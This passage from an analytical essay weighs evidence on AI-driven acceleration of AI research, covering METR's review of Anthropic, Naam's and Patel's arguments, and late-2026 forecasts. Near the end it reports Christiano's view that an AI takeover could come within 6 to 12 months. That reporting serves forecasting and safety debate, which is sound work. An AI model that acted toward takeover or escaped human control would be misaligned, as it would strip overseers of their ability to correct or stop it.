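By the same calculation, the next doubling would need much more labour. If algorithms originally supplied half of all progress, they would have to improve seven times as fast to make total progress four times as fast. That would take 49 times the original labour, even before the easy ideas run out. AI may be able to supply this labour, since companies can run many copies of it. But a feedback loop that has doubled the rate of progress with ten times the labour will not necessarily double it again with the next improvement.

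Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company publicly put the speed-up below that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A factor of two has no special significance for a runaway, and one year at double speed is consistent with either steady or runaway growth. If the pace doubles and stays there, each year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again every year,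 the following years bring four and then eight.

### Naam, Patel and Smith

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. His estimate puts AI research well below the returns threshold, whereas Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the research returns r was slightly above it.

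Naam also wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration. METR's findings make that hard to defend in Anthropic's case. They weaken his main claim less, because a feedback loop can speed up research considerably and still be too weak to sustain itself.

Naam's second essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), criticizes the use of METR's horizons in forecasts. It compares them with records of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's data gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September at 80 per cent success. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

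The twelve-minute figure and OpenAI's statement that AI routinely completes tasks that would take days can both be true if success depends less on how long a task is than on how messy it is. An AI may finish many long, well-defined jobs while failing more than a fifth of the short, vague ones. It can still save a lot of time if people can spot the failures quickly.

Naam discusses the objection that real work includes impossible requests. If 15 per cent of requests are impossible, an AI must complete 94 per cent of the others to succeed at 80 per cent overall. Assuming its risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, this higher success rate shortens its horizon by a factor of a little under four. That would explain only a small part of a 133-fold gap, although the effect becomes enormous as the impossible share approaches 20 per cent. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic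 may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic's detailed figures could be used to test this, and Naam calls withholding them irresponsible.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had studied training data with Han, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but argues that it doesn't need to be good at most jobs. If AI becomes very good at AI research, the resulting methods should improve its other abilities too. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for translation but also turned out to work for images and much else. Patel imagines AI researchers making all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in a single year. Those models are about six years apart, so progress would be roughly six times faster.

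A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that someone must define a good measure before developers can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it can derive general relativity. He added that most improvements in public training data have come from better filtering and better artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects.

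METR's results give Wu's objection some weight, since AI failed to design even one useful evaluation. People could keep designing the measures themselves, but research would then have to wait for new measures whenever the AI became too capable for the old ones, which could prevent the very short cycles that a takeoff needs. Patel's point about the generality of learning methods is stronger, because it rests on what has already happened several times.

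In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an intelligence explosion, and he suspects that this is the wrong frame. Two months earlier, in his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not it exploded into "an actual god in 2027". He is right that AI could become extremely capable, and dangerous, through steady progress, but the difference between 2027 and 2040 still matters a great deal to anyone who has to pass a law or test a safety method before such AI arrives.

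### The forecasts of late 2026

Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that could automate all white-collar work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the group's timelines have shrunk dramatically. He puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, which he says is lower than the group's own estimate. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028.

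These forecasts largely respond to the same report, so they are not independent evidence of a runaway. Mowshowitz complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing the speed-up. The size of the surprise is still informative. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Paul Christiano had long defended a gradual takeoff, but according to Mowshowitz, he said in an interview with Patel that he expected very rapid progress soon, and he described a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

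Mowshowitz presents Christiano's forecast as a response to METR's report. This suggests that Christiano mainly changed his view of how soon rapid progress will come. He had always expected a sharp acceleration eventually, with AI systems becoming mediocre researchers before they became great ones. That order has held so far. AI has been speeding up research at Anthropic while people still direct most of it, and this did not require a single system to cross a hidden threshold.

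His suggestion that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe looks less accurate, because the economy still grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. If AI took over within the next 12 months, it would probably do so before any such boom, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.
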